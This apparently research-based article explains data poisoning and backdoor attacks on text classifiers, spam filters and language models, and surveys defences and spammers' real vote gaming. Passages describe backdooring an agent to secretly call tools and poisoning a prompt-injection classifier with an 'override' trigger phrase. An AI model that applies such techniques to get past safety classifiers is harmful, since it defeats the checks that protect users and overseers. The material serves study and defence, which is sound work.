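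Word counts suggest that this is because adding genuine texts gives the model no new information about a phrase that never occurs in them. Fifty planted reviews give such a phrase a raw score of 1.00 whether there are 10,000 genuine reviews or a million. If the phrase occurs naturally, even rarely, its score falls as genuine reviews are added. Suppose one genuine review in 5,000 contains it, regardless of label. Among 10,000 genuine reviews, the 50 planted ones raise its score to 0.98, as in the second row of the first table. Among a million, 200 genuine reviews contain the phrase, and the score only reaches 0.60. Souly and colleagues used artificial triggers. An attacker who used a company's name, which also occurs in genuine reviews, would probably need more planted examples as the dataset grows.

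The fine-tuning experiment is closer to text classification than the pre-training one, because the model chooses between two responses and each training example includes the response the attacker wants. It supports counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their percentage. The number 250 doesn't carry over to text classification, because it comes from pre-training documents averaging 1,680 tokens, whereas an SST-2 sentence has about 19 words. Those documents also contain the unwanted behaviour in their own text, so no annotator labels them before the model is trained on them. In the smaller SST-2 training set, 250 texts would be 3.6% of the data, which is not a tiny share. The backdoors from pre-training also didn't survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

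The number of planted examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make an AI agent secretly call a software tool when a trigger appears. The attack needed at least 750 planted examples, and usually about 1,000, to succeed at least 90% of the time. In the smallest training set, 750 examples made up nearly half of the data. Adding clean data didn't protect the model, and it helped keep the backdoor hidden when the trigger was absent.

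### A prompt classifier with a backdoor

A much smaller number was enough in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), which studied a classifier that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The classifier was a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that a user downloads and combines with a standard language model. Here the attacker trains the adapter, so the user never sees the poisoned data.

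The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical document about the internet. Lelle put it in front of malicious prompts, labeled them harmless and added them to 546 genuine examples. Ten planted examples had almost no effect. With 15, the classifier let through 31% of malicious test prompts with the trigger. It let through 73% with 20 planted examples and all of them with 25. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95%. The attack needed fewer planted examples on a model with about five times as many parameters, succeeding 58% of the time with five and nearly always with 15.

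Lelle then varied the phrase. References to other RFC documents set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but references in the same form to other standards, such as ISO's, did so only 17% of the time. The classifier had learned to respond to the token "RFC" and not to citations in general. The learned trigger depends on the model and the phrase. A Llama model trained on the same trigger responded to the word "per" at the start of the prompt, even when random words followed it. With another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the original model learned to respond to a combination of tokens instead of a single one. Attackers may therefore not know exactly what they have planted until they test it, and defenders have even less information.

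Lelle tried two ways of detecting a poisoned adapter. In the first, the defender puts many phrases in front of malicious prompts and looks for those that change the classification unusually often. This separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones when some of the test phrases shared tokens with the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without false alarms, although one of its two metrics failed completely on the "system override" trigger. The second method measures only how unevenly the weight changes are spread across the adapter. It was perfect on the original model, but on the larger one it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

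Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can also poison safety classifiers that retrain automatically on new data, with poisoning rates near 1%.

### What the attacker gives up

The discreteness of words barely hinders an attacker who controls both the text and the label. The attacker has to choose only one phrase, and the experiments suggest that many rare phrases will work. Gradients are necessary only if the attacker wants to keep the phrase out of the planted texts, as Wallace and colleagues did.

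However, anyone can find the phrase. In the first example, "teapot" appears in 50 reviews, all labeled positive. If half of all reviews are positive, the odds of this happening by chance are about one in 10¹⁵. The consistency that makes the link easy to learn also makes it easy to detect by counting. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, defended against their own earlier attack by locating the words of the trigger sentence. Kurita and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary on a finished model, and the triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment classifier, though less so in the spam filter.

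A trigger based on sentence structure or style is harder to search for than an inserted word or sentence. Human readers in the *Hidden Killer* study recognised most texts with inserted words or sentences but very few with altered sentence structure. However, the attacker needs a paraphrasing program, and the trigger is harder for the model to learn.

The trigger also has to reach the trained classifier intact, but the victim can alter the text first. In *Hidden Killer*, deleting words that looked out of place cut the success rate of rare-word triggers against BERT from 100% to 40%.

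A company name partly solves this problem, because customers will write it without being asked. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers and still made the classifier label every negative test sentence positive. But they altered the model's weights, whereas an attacker who can only add training texts would have to compete with all the correctly labeled genuine reviews that mention the company.

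## Tests of defences for text training sets

Counting which words always appear with the same label can expose a planted phrase, but a defender seldom knows in advance to look for one. Researchers have also tried other measures, such as a text's effect on accuracy or how unusual its wording is. Most of their tests used attacks that were not designed to evade the defence, so the results overstate how well it would work against a real attacker, who can read the published research and adapt.

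### Effect on accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences for SpamBayes alongside their attacks on it. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what a new email does to the filter before the email enters the training set:

1. Draw 20 messages from the existing pool for training and 50 for testing, about half of them spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
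3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five different draws, and reject the email if the average damage is too large.

A single email has a larger effect because the training set is tiny. Suppose the set has ten ham and ten spam messages, and a word appears in one ham message and no spam. Adding one dictionary email as spam raises the word's raw score from 0 to 0.48. In a training set of 10,000 messages, the same email would raise the score of an equally common word to only 0.002.

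Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the test set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two numbers caught every attack email without a false alarm.

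RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. The 50 test messages probably contain nothing like the one future message the attack is meant to block. A defender who knew which messages an attacker might want to block could add similar ones to the test set, but Nelson and colleagues did not try this.

Nelson and colleagues also did not test RONI against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could send shorter word lists, each doing no more damage than ordinary spam, but would then need more emails. They accepted that an attacker could adjust emails to avoid checks on size or vocabulary, and chose not to pursue that "arms race".

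Their second defence leaves the poisoned emails in the training set and moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but it tends to raise the scores of spam too, so the order of the messages may survive. The defender trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

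The lower threshold goes where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. For example, a score with 5 spam messages below it and 95 ham messages above it could serve as the lower threshold. Any message that scores between the two thresholds counts as "unsure".

Under the dictionary attacks, the adjusted filter never labeled ham as spam, and it marked only a moderate share of ham as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure too, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, because the adjustment that protected ham had raised the upper threshold above the scores of nearly all the spam. Users would get their legitimate mail but have to sort the spam themselves, which is much of what the attacker wanted. The experiment was preliminary and, again, did not test an attacker who knew of the defence.

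### Odd wording

A language model can measure how unusual a text is. Its perplexity on a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Broken sentences tend to score high.

Wallace and colleagues used this to look for their own planted sentences, which made a classifier label text containing "James Bond" as positive, though the sentences did not contain the name. They ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the 6,920 whole sentences in SST-2 and the 50 planted ones, then ranked them from least to most predictable. Reading the top 622 sentences, or 9% of the data, would uncover 18 of the 50, compared with four or five if the 622 were chosen at random. The ranking helps, but less than the planted sentences' broken English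 would suggest, because film critics also write sentences that are hard to predict, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites".

ONION, a defence from 2020, applies the same idea to single words. It deletes words whose removal makes a text much more ordinary, such as "bb" in "the film is full bb of charm". *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested it at a poisoning rate of 10% with false labels. On SST-2, ONION cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 24% and that of a fixed sentence from 100% to 50%. A sentence-structure trigger stayed at 89% because it had no odd word to delete. On news articles, even rare-word triggers succeeded 99% of the time.

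None of these attackers had adapted to perplexity checks, but in principle they could easily do so by writing fluently. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* judged in 2022 that ONION would hardly work against triggers generated to fit their context, and that no defence stopped every attack.

### Distance from other texts

A defender can also compare texts by the numbers that a neural model computes for them. Wallace and colleagues measured the distance from each training sentence to the nearest test sentence that named the film, then inspected the closest ones first. They found 42 of the 50 planted sentences, but had to inspect 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data, to do so. The first half of the planted sentences were easy to find by either distance or perplexity, but the last few were scattered so widely that finding them could require reading up to half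 the training set.

Another drawback of the distance check is that the defender must already know the trigger phrase, so it only helps with cleaning up after someone has noticed, for example, that a model classifies every review of a James Bond film as positive. Wallace and colleagues designed both checks around the known weaknesses of their own planted sentences, and did not adapt the attack to evade the checks.

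Koh and colleagues had already shown that attackers could get past five anomaly detectors, several of which rely on distance. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when such filters can stop an attacker who knows their exact limits. The attacker tries to steer a logistic regression model, which updates its weights after every example, to weights he has chosen. Limiting the size of each example is always a weak defence, because the number of planted examples he needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision he wants. Getting ten times closer to the chosen weights therefore takes a fixed number of extra examples.

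A limit on how far training examples can be from their class average can be useless or unbreakable. The attack is fast if the limit admits an example made up entirely of zeros, but the attacker can't reach the target with any number of planted examples if the limit excludes every example that pushes toward it.

For word counts, the limit on distance from the class average will usually be loose. Suppose every genuine email contains 100 different words once each, and the squared length of the class average is 20. The average squared distance of these emails from the class average is then 100 − 20 = 80, but an empty email's squared distance is only 20. Any limit that keeps typical emails therefore also keeps the empty one.

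The discreteness of text helps the defender against the fast attack, which plants examples that point exactly from the current weights to the target. Such examples would generally require fractional and even negative word counts. An attacker might get a similar push from several whole-word texts, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed. A proof that a filter is unbreakable also holds for text, because real texts are a subset of the points it covers.

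### Learning from a few confirmed examples

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) needs a handful of training examples that an investigator has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It compares every other example with this handful, giving the most similar ones the most weight, and removes the example if the poisoned ones hold at least half the total weight. With 20 clean images and 2 poisoned ones, it found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, across three kinds of targeted attack. It removed at most 2% of the data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Against four clean-label backdoors, it cut success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

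Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on photographs, not on text, and they write that other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. The method depends on a network, trained on other photographs, that places planted images near one another. Han and colleagues also describe how an attacker could make the planted examples less alike, but they leave testing this to future work.

A result from chat models suggests that confirmed examples of clean and poisoned text won't always be enough to tell the two apart. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a classifier trained to sort fine-tuning data into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, with 12,000 samples of each. It classified 40% of new samples correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing.

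### Training the model less

Wallace and colleagues noticed that RoBERTa's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of ordinary sentences rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the attack kept climbing. A defender who stops training early therefore loses a little accuracy but gets a weaker backdoor. They describe this for the simpler attack, in which the planted sentences name the film.

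Early stopping requires no knowledge of the attack, but a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success, so he can't tell when to stop. Wallace and colleagues did not test early stopping against an attacker who expected it. Such an attacker could presumably plant more sentences so that the model learns the trigger sooner.

A related defence, R-Adapter, limits the model's capacity and learning rate as well as the length of training. In Pei and colleagues' tests on SST-2, it reduced the success rate of rare-word triggers to 16%, but a fixed trigger sentence still succeeded 92% of the time. A sentence made of common words was evidently easy enough to learn even under these limits.

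### The influence of single words

Deleting a word and running the model again shows how much the word affects the prediction. Chen and Dai's keyword search, mentioned earlier, works this way, and later defences refine it. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) uses a pre-trained model to pick the most suspicious token in each text, keeps the tokens strongly tied to one label, and checks whether deleting them changes a poisoned classifier's prediction. In its tests, this method identified every trigger and removed 95% of the poisoned texts, with few false alarms.

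How well such searches work depends on the attack. Pei and colleagues found that after Chen and Dai's search, a fixed trigger sentence succeeded 34% of the time on SST-2 when the planted texts had false labels, but every time when the labels were correct and the poisoning rate was 20%.

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, average the effect of each word over the whole training set. They first train a small temporary classifier on a balanced part of the data. For every word w in every text x that carries the target label, they calculate

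S(w, x) = f(x) − f(x without w)

where f is the classifier's score for that label before it becomes a probability. They average S over all the texts that contain the word, flag the words with the highest averages, and delete every text with the target label that contains a flagged word. The final model trains on what is left. The whole procedure adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

The researchers tested SCOUT on SST-2, IMDB and a set of news articles, against four standard attacks at poisoning rates of 5% to 10%. They also designed attacks whose triggers fit naturally in the text. In one, the name of a fictional app, "TikTalk", makes a mental-health classifier label a social media addict as healthy. In another, the word "fever" biases a diagnosis toward high blood pressure. The table gives the attacks' success rates against DistilBERT, in percent. The first four rows are for SST-2.

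| Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 96 | 30 | 15 |
| Fixed sentence | 98 | 42 | 27 |
| Sentence structure | 99 | 72 | 56 |
| Biblical style | 98 | 70 | 42 |
| "TikTalk" | 100 | 67 | 44 |
| "fever" | 94 | 73 | 31 |

SCOUT beats ONION in every row, and its lead is largest for "fever", which a fluency check would not flag in a list of symptoms. Many attacks still succeed, however. On MobileBERT, another small model, the biblical style succeeded 67% of the time on SST-2 after cleaning. This is as expected, because SCOUT looks for single influential words and a style is spread over many.

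Some of the figures should be treated with caution. With MobileBERT, the fixed-sentence attack on SST-2 never succeeded after cleaning, although the cleaned model misclassified about 10% of ordinary sentences. At that error rate, it would probably misclassify a few of the triggered sentences too.

SCOUT also needs to know which label the attacker wants, though a defender could run it once for each label. Because it flags a fixed share of words, it will flag some even in clean data, probably including legitimate ones such as "brilliant". Afane and colleagues leave attackers who know about the defence to future work. Such an attacker could put several trigger words in each planted text, any one of which would be enough, so that deleting a single word would change little.

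Tests of newer defences often use only the easiest trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports that its method of choosing clean training examples works about as well on text as SEEP, an older defence. Its text experiment uses the rare word "cf" as the trigger.

### Guarantees from a vote

A defender can limit the effect of any planted text without having to detect it. The simplest way is to split the training set into parts, train a model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. Each poisoned text then affects only one model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives the same reason for using this design against false labels.

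Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, state the rule for how many changes a vote can withstand. They assume the worst, that one changed training example is enough to turn its model's vote to any answer the attacker likes. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result is safe from k changed examples whenever

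V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 21 models classify a review, and 15 vote negative and 6 positive. The lead is 9, so k is 4. Four changed examples can narrow the vote to 11 to 10, which is still negative, but a fifth can make the result positive.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data, the model and how the defender trains it, but it is of little use against more than a few planted texts. Pei and colleagues give the example of HSOL, a set of 5,823 short texts labeled as toxic or normal. A poisoning rate of 1% means about 58 planted texts, so the defender needs at least 116 models, each trained on about 50 texts, and such models classify poorly. Pei and colleagues tested the method with 200 models for HSOL and SST-2 and 3,000 for a much larger set of news articles. They could guarantee correct classifications for only 12% of the relevant HSOL test texts, and for none in the other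 two sets.

The TextGuard defence splits the vocabulary instead of the training set. A hash function, which turns any word into a fixed but arbitrary number, assigns each word to one of m groups. TextGuard then divides the words of every training text into m pieces, one for each group, and gives each piece the label of the whole text. A separate model trains on each group's pieces. If an attacker plants the word "teapot" in a thousand reviews, it can mislead only one model, because the word always lands in the same group.

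To classify a new review, TextGuard cuts it up in the same way and takes a vote. Suppose there are seven groups, and without the trigger the vote on a hostile review would be six negative and one positive. A trigger of two words, such as "blue teapot", can corrupt at most two groups. If both switch sides, the vote is 4 to 3 and the review still counts as negative. A third trigger word could make it 3 to 4. In general, with ties going to the original verdict, a review is safe from a trigger of up to

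(votes for the verdict − votes for the runner-up) / 2

words, rounded down. Seven groups can never guarantee protection against more than three words.

With a one-word trigger, a poisoning rate of 1% and false labels, Pei and colleagues guaranteed correct classification of 39% of the test texts for SST-2, 62% for HSOL and 76% for the news articles. Raising the rate to 10% lowered these figures by at most three percentage points. Longer triggers lowered them far more. With seven groups on HSOL and a 10% poisoning rate, the guarantee covered 56% of texts for one trigger word, 32% for two and 12% for three.

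These figures are low partly because each model gets only fragments of sentences, with the words sorted into a fixed order. The sorting stops an attacker from using word order as a trigger, but it also breaks up phrases such as "not bad". The guarantee doesn't undo false labels either. At a poisoning rate of 30%, its coverage on HSOL for one trigger word fell to 22%.

Splitting the data protects against a few planted texts of any kind, while splitting the vocabulary protects against any number of planted texts if the trigger has only a few words. TextGuard's guarantee doesn't cover a biblical style used as a trigger, because the style involves too many words. It also doesn't cover concealed texts like those of Wallace and colleagues, which don't contain the trigger and can influence every group at once.

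For everyday use, Pei and colleagues give up the guarantee to gain accuracy. This version separates only words that look like possible triggers, and gives each model the full text of a new input. On SST-2 with correct labels and a 20% poisoning rate, a fixed trigger sentence succeeded 18% of the time against this version and at least 97% of the time against each of the five older defences they tried. Sentence-structure triggers succeeded 18% to 44% of the time, depending on the dataset and on whether the labels were correct. When the training data were clean, the defence lowered accuracy by about two to three percentage points.

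The TextGuard paper also tested an attacker who knew how the defence works and chose three trigger words that fall in three different groups. On HSOL with false labels, the attack's success rate rose from 10% to 23%, but the seven-group vote still stopped most of the attacks.

Voting can also defend models that write text. Ghitu and Wicker report that it cut the success rate of practical backdoors from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model in the vote has to run on every input, and they call the resulting delay an open problem.

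### Whether discreteness helps the defender

TextGuard works because words are discrete: every copy of "teapot" is identical, so the hash function always sends it to the same group. A patch in a photograph can vary slightly in brightness between copies, and each version would get a different hash value. SCOUT and BFClass also benefit from discreteness, because a 20-word sentence has only 20 single words to delete.

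The discreteness of text also rules out some defences. Adding random noise to every pixel gives an image classifier a guarantee against small changes. Pei and colleagues point out that adding noise to embeddings gives no such guarantee for text, because inserting a word is a large change. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi classifiers, notes that gradient-based defences also run into limits on discrete text.

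An attacker also can't change a word as subtly as he can change a pixel. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels. A reader can see every changed word in a text but may not suspect it. Readers missed most of the planted texts that You and Lowd wrote in informal language.

Defenders' clearest advantage has been the broken English that word-by-word search tends to produce, but it exposed only 18 of 50 planted sentences in the first 622 texts checked. Attackers can now avoid this broken English by using a language model to write complete sentences. The planted texts can then have lower perplexity than genuine film reviews. When they do, a defender who discards the texts with the highest perplexity would throw away genuine reviews and keep the poisoned ones.

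## What has been observed in working email and review systems

Most of the attackers in these experiments chose or changed the text of the planted examples. The spammers whom researchers have caught tampering with the training data of real email filters changed the labels instead, using the "not spam" button that every user has.

### Voting for spam

Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter, but most webmail users label few emails or none, so a large service can't rely on that and trains a shared filter on everyone's labels. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, most of them researchers at Yahoo, pointed out in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) that because anyone can open an account, a spammer can open many and use them to train the filter to let his mail through.

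*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them, which the researchers call vote gaming. Their detection method, which used clustering to group accounts that behave alike, flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised.

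They report a false positive rate of 0.17%, which normally means the share of innocent accounts that a method flags by mistake. Among 100 million innocent accounts, that would be 170,000 mistakes. The method was still nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which look for bots that send spam. One likely reason is that accounts used only for voting send no spam.

False votes help the spammer in two ways. They put spam into the training data labelled as ham, so the filter learns to associate its words with legitimate mail. They also help keep the sending computer's address from being blocked. Suppose a provider blocks an address once 80% of the votes on its mail are "spam". A new address sends 100,000 emails, and 400 recipients report them. If bots in 200 other accounts vote "not spam", the share of spam votes falls from 100% to 67%, and the address isn't blocked. A few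 hundred votes can have this effect because most recipients never vote. Delaying a block is useful to a spammer who keeps changing addresses. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, found that lists of known bad addresses already could not keep up with spam from new ones.

Vote gaming is a form of label flipping, which did little damage to sanitized data in the Enron experiments. But the attacker in those experiments wanted the filter to make mistakes on all kinds of email, whereas a spammer only needs it to accept his current messages. The best text for him to label as ham is the spam he wants to deliver, so he doesn't have to search for words to plant.

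### A filter that is partly personal

Attenberg and colleagues proposed a filter that limits the damage from false votes. Each word in an email enters a linear classifier twice, once on its own and once joined to the recipient's user ID. If a user named Barney likes emails about Viagra, the filter can learn that "viagra" generally indicates spam but "BARNEY_viagra" does not. Unusual votes then affect mainly the voter's own mail.

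On 3.2 million emails from 400,000 Yahoo users, a version of this filter with enough memory let through 30% less spam than a purely shared one. Even users who had labelled few or no emails benefited. Attenberg and colleagues suggest that the personal part of the filter absorbed odd labels, some possibly from spammers, but users who honestly disagreed about whether newsletters are spam would produce the same effect.

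They also simulated malicious users on a public set of 75,419 emails by randomizing the labels from 20% or 40% of the recipients. The partly personal filter again did better, as long as it had enough memory. They argue that random labels are a harder test than consistently false ones, because a personal filter can learn to reverse the labels of a user who is always wrong.

Giving each user personal weights in addition to the shared ones protects other users from a few accounts that vote a lot, but less so from many accounts that each vote once. Under the gradient rule for a linear model, each vote moves a word's shared weight and the voter's personal weight by the same amount. If one account votes 1,000 times, its personal weight gets 1,000 updates and can account for much of the odd behaviour. If 1,000 accounts vote once each, the shared weight still gets 1,000 updates, but each personal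 weight gets only one. An attacker with a million compromised accounts can spread votes across them in this way.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that he and his colleagues at Google were seeing some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary that Gmail's classifier had learned. Spammers made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them got more spam into inboxes.

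He recommends three safeguards. One is to stop a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. The provider can cap the number of examples per user or give each additional report less weight. If a user's second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 1,000 reports count as much as about 7.5 full ones. But these limits work only if attackers can't easily get many accounts. Even with one vote per account, the accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged could have supplied 1.1 million labels.

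The provider should also compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one before relying on it. It can run both on the same live traffic without acting on the new one's verdicts, try the new one on a fraction of users, or test it on old data. The provider can then see a sudden change in what counts as spam before it affects everyone.

Finally, the provider should keep a fixed set of typical attacks and normal emails that any new classifier must classify correctly before launch. False votes can't change the labels in this set. But the set will reveal an attack only if it contains emails like the ones the attack affects. The RONI defence for SpamBayes failed against focused attacks for a similar reason.

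Gmail also combined several classifiers and other checks, including a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier and a neural network. Bursztein presents this mainly as a defence against evasion, but it also means an attacker who skews one classifier may still have to get past the others.

### Kaspersky attacks its own filter

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes an experiment in which the security company poisoned one of its own models to test how well such safeguards work. The model and data came from a working system, but this was a vendor's test of its own product, not an observed attack.

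Kaspersky's DeepQuarantine model holds suspicious emails back while the company updates its other filters. It uses the Message-Id (a code that identifies each email), the name of the sender's mail program and the order of the technical headers, but not the text of the message. Its training labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's anti-spam system on customers' mail.

The imagined attacker wants a rival company's emails to be quarantined. He sends Kaspersky's customers spam with headers that imitate the rival's, and puts obvious advertising or known phishing links in the body. The body is there only to make the anti-spam system label the messages as spam, like the spammy words in the fake Helios emails. DeepQuarantine then learns to associate the headers with that label. The attacker writes the messages from a template, without any optimisation.

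The attack worked when about 5% of the training data was poisoned. In a training set of 100 million emails, that would be about 5 million poisoned emails, which Kaspersky expects its monitoring would probably notice.

A backdoor needed far fewer planted emails, with 0.1% of the total, or 100,000 in 100 million, being enough. Some mail programs include the sending time in the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the planted emails a timestamp matching the day the new model would be released. On that day, the rival's own mail program inserts the trigger.

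The model didn't always learn exactly what the attacker intended. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it relied mostly on the timestamp and also quarantined more emails from other companies whose Message-Ids began with a timestamp.

Both attacks barely changed precision or recall (the share of spam that the model catches), so the usual quality checks did not reveal them. One reason is that the researchers put the same proportion of poisoned emails in the test data as in the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail. A model that had learned the false association was therefore scored as correct on those test emails. A separate, hand-checked test set would avoid this, but Securelist questions how long such a set stays current as email changes.

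The researchers then compared how the old and new models scored legitimate email. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If 1% of legitimate emails moved from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the distance would be 0.008. They treated a distance as suspicious if it was larger than the usual distance between clean models trained at different times. This test detected both the ordinary attack and the release-day backdoor.

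Comparing the poisoned model with the old one on current mail failed to reveal the poisoning when the trigger timestamp was a year ahead, because the poisoned model behaves normally until that date. Kaspersky's remaining suggestion is to audit the training data for possible triggers.

### Hidden text in recent spam

Recent reports about manipulated text in real spam describe evasion. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails containing hidden, harmless text between April and July 2026. Recipients saw an offer of expiring rewards or gift cards. The source code also contained random stories and notes, with words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book", to outweigh suspicious words such as "rewards". Barracuda's term for this, "poisoned payload", refers to the email, not to training data.

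The method is the old padding trick, except that the added text is better hidden and a language model can write a different story for every email. Cisco Talos, a security research group, monitored the practice from March 2024 to July 2025 and found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email. In one phishing email, the visible text was English, but hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection.

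In another campaign, Microsoft (2026) found phishing emails in which an invisible character split "funding" into "fun" and "ding". The reader sees the normal word, but a classifier may get different tokens. The number of emails with such characters jumped from about 21,000 on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and the campaign peaked later that month at 2.37 million a day. The campaign almost entirely stopped using the technique after mid-May. The technique probably achieved little against Microsoft's own filters, where other layers of protection flagged over 99% of the messages.

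Phishing emails with hidden words can affect a filter that later trains on them. For example, a word-counting filter might train on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and then on 100 phishing emails that show the word "rewards" and hide the word "notes".

- If the emails fooled the filter and it retrains on its own verdicts, they enter as ham. If "rewards" was in 10 ham and 500 spam messages, its raw score falls from 0.98 to 0.82, so the next such email gets through more easily.
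- If users correct the mistake, the emails enter as spam. If "notes" was in 200 ham and 20 spam messages, its score rises from 0.09 to 0.37, so the filter becomes more suspicious of ordinary mail.

The second case is the side effect that Postini warned about in the early dispute over Bayesian poisoning. A provider can avoid it by removing hidden text before training. Microsoft can also take a picture of a message and read the text from it, so its filter analyses only what the recipient would see.

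Invisible characters may help the defender, because they are so rare in normal mail that a filter can learn to treat them as a sign of spam. But Microsoft's first detection rule, which flagged every such character, also caught legitimate emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. A filter that learned the rule from examples could make the same mistake.

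Some companies openly sell fake engagement, which resembles vote gaming more closely than hidden text does. WarmInbox, a Gmail add-on whose listing dates from November 2025, simulates opens, clicks and replies through a network of inboxes to keep a customer's mail out of the spam folder. According to Growbots' *Google Bans Cold Email Warmup*, Google has taken measures against such services, though Growbots sells marketing tools and has an interest in the matter. The services aim to improve a sender's reputation, and they would poison a classifier only if the email provider also used opens and replies as training labels. The sellers offer no evidence that providers do this.

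### Fake reviews

Fake reviews are common, but they are usually meant to influence shoppers. *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes businesses that hire professionals to post reviews that raise a product's rating and ranking. Sophisticated spammers also try to evade the site's detectors. Real data on such evasion are scarce, so Ge and colleagues simulated it with a program. To make the ratings look natural, the program chooses how many reviews to post and how many stars to give, but it doesn't choose the reviews' words.

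Fake reviews aimed at shoppers can end up in training data if a developer collects them and uses their star ratings as labels. They may do little harm to a sentiment classifier overall, because a fake five-star review that calls the food delicious correctly teaches the model that "delicious" is positive. They are more likely to distort how the classifier treats names. Suppose a set of 50,000 positive and 50,000 negative reviews mentions a restaurant in 10 of each. If the owner buys 100 glowing reviews that name the restaurant, the name's raw score (the share of reviews mentioning it that are positive) rises from 0.50 to 0.92, which gives the classifier a weak, unintended backdoor.

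The effect is worse for a model meant to detect fake reviews. Any fake the site missed enters the training data labelled as genuine, so the model learns to accept others like it. Sites remove some fakes before publishing reviews, which reduces the problem but leaves the fakes hardest to detect.

An attacker trying to poison a model would choose texts for their effect on a classifier, and might not care whether any shopper read them. The businesses in the study by Ge and colleagues did not have this aim, and neither did the 4chan users who, according to Bursztein, left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Bursztein classes this as data poisoning because it abused a feedback system, but the users wanted to lower the app's ranking in the app stores, which ratings can do without retraining any text classifier. These cases aren't confirmed poisonings of a text model, but they show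 that people can post false reviews in bulk, which is the access a poisoner would need.

### Attacks that would go unnoticed

In the documented attacks on working filters, spammers changed labels in bulk and did not optimise words. Subtler attacks may have gone unreported, since email providers publish little about their filters, partly because the details would help spammers. Francisco Jáñez-Martino, who studies spam detection at the University of León, told the news site Daily Dot that companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft "hardly ever publish papers where they explain their filters". Even Attenberg and colleagues, who described their method, withheld exact performance figures for Yahoo's data.

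Bulk attacks are also the easiest to find. Ramachandran and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike, and a sudden surge of "not spam" reports stands out from normal traffic. Fifty carefully written messages would not stand out, and if they affected only emails from one company, the company might attribute the missing mail to an ordinary filtering error.

Spammers may also have little reason to poison a classifier, because poisoning takes time to work and the next training run can undo it. Adding an invisible character to a word takes effect at once and needs no access to training data. An attacker who wants to block one company's mail or protect one product from criticism has more to gain than a spammer from a small, lasting change to a classifier, and more reason to keep it secret.
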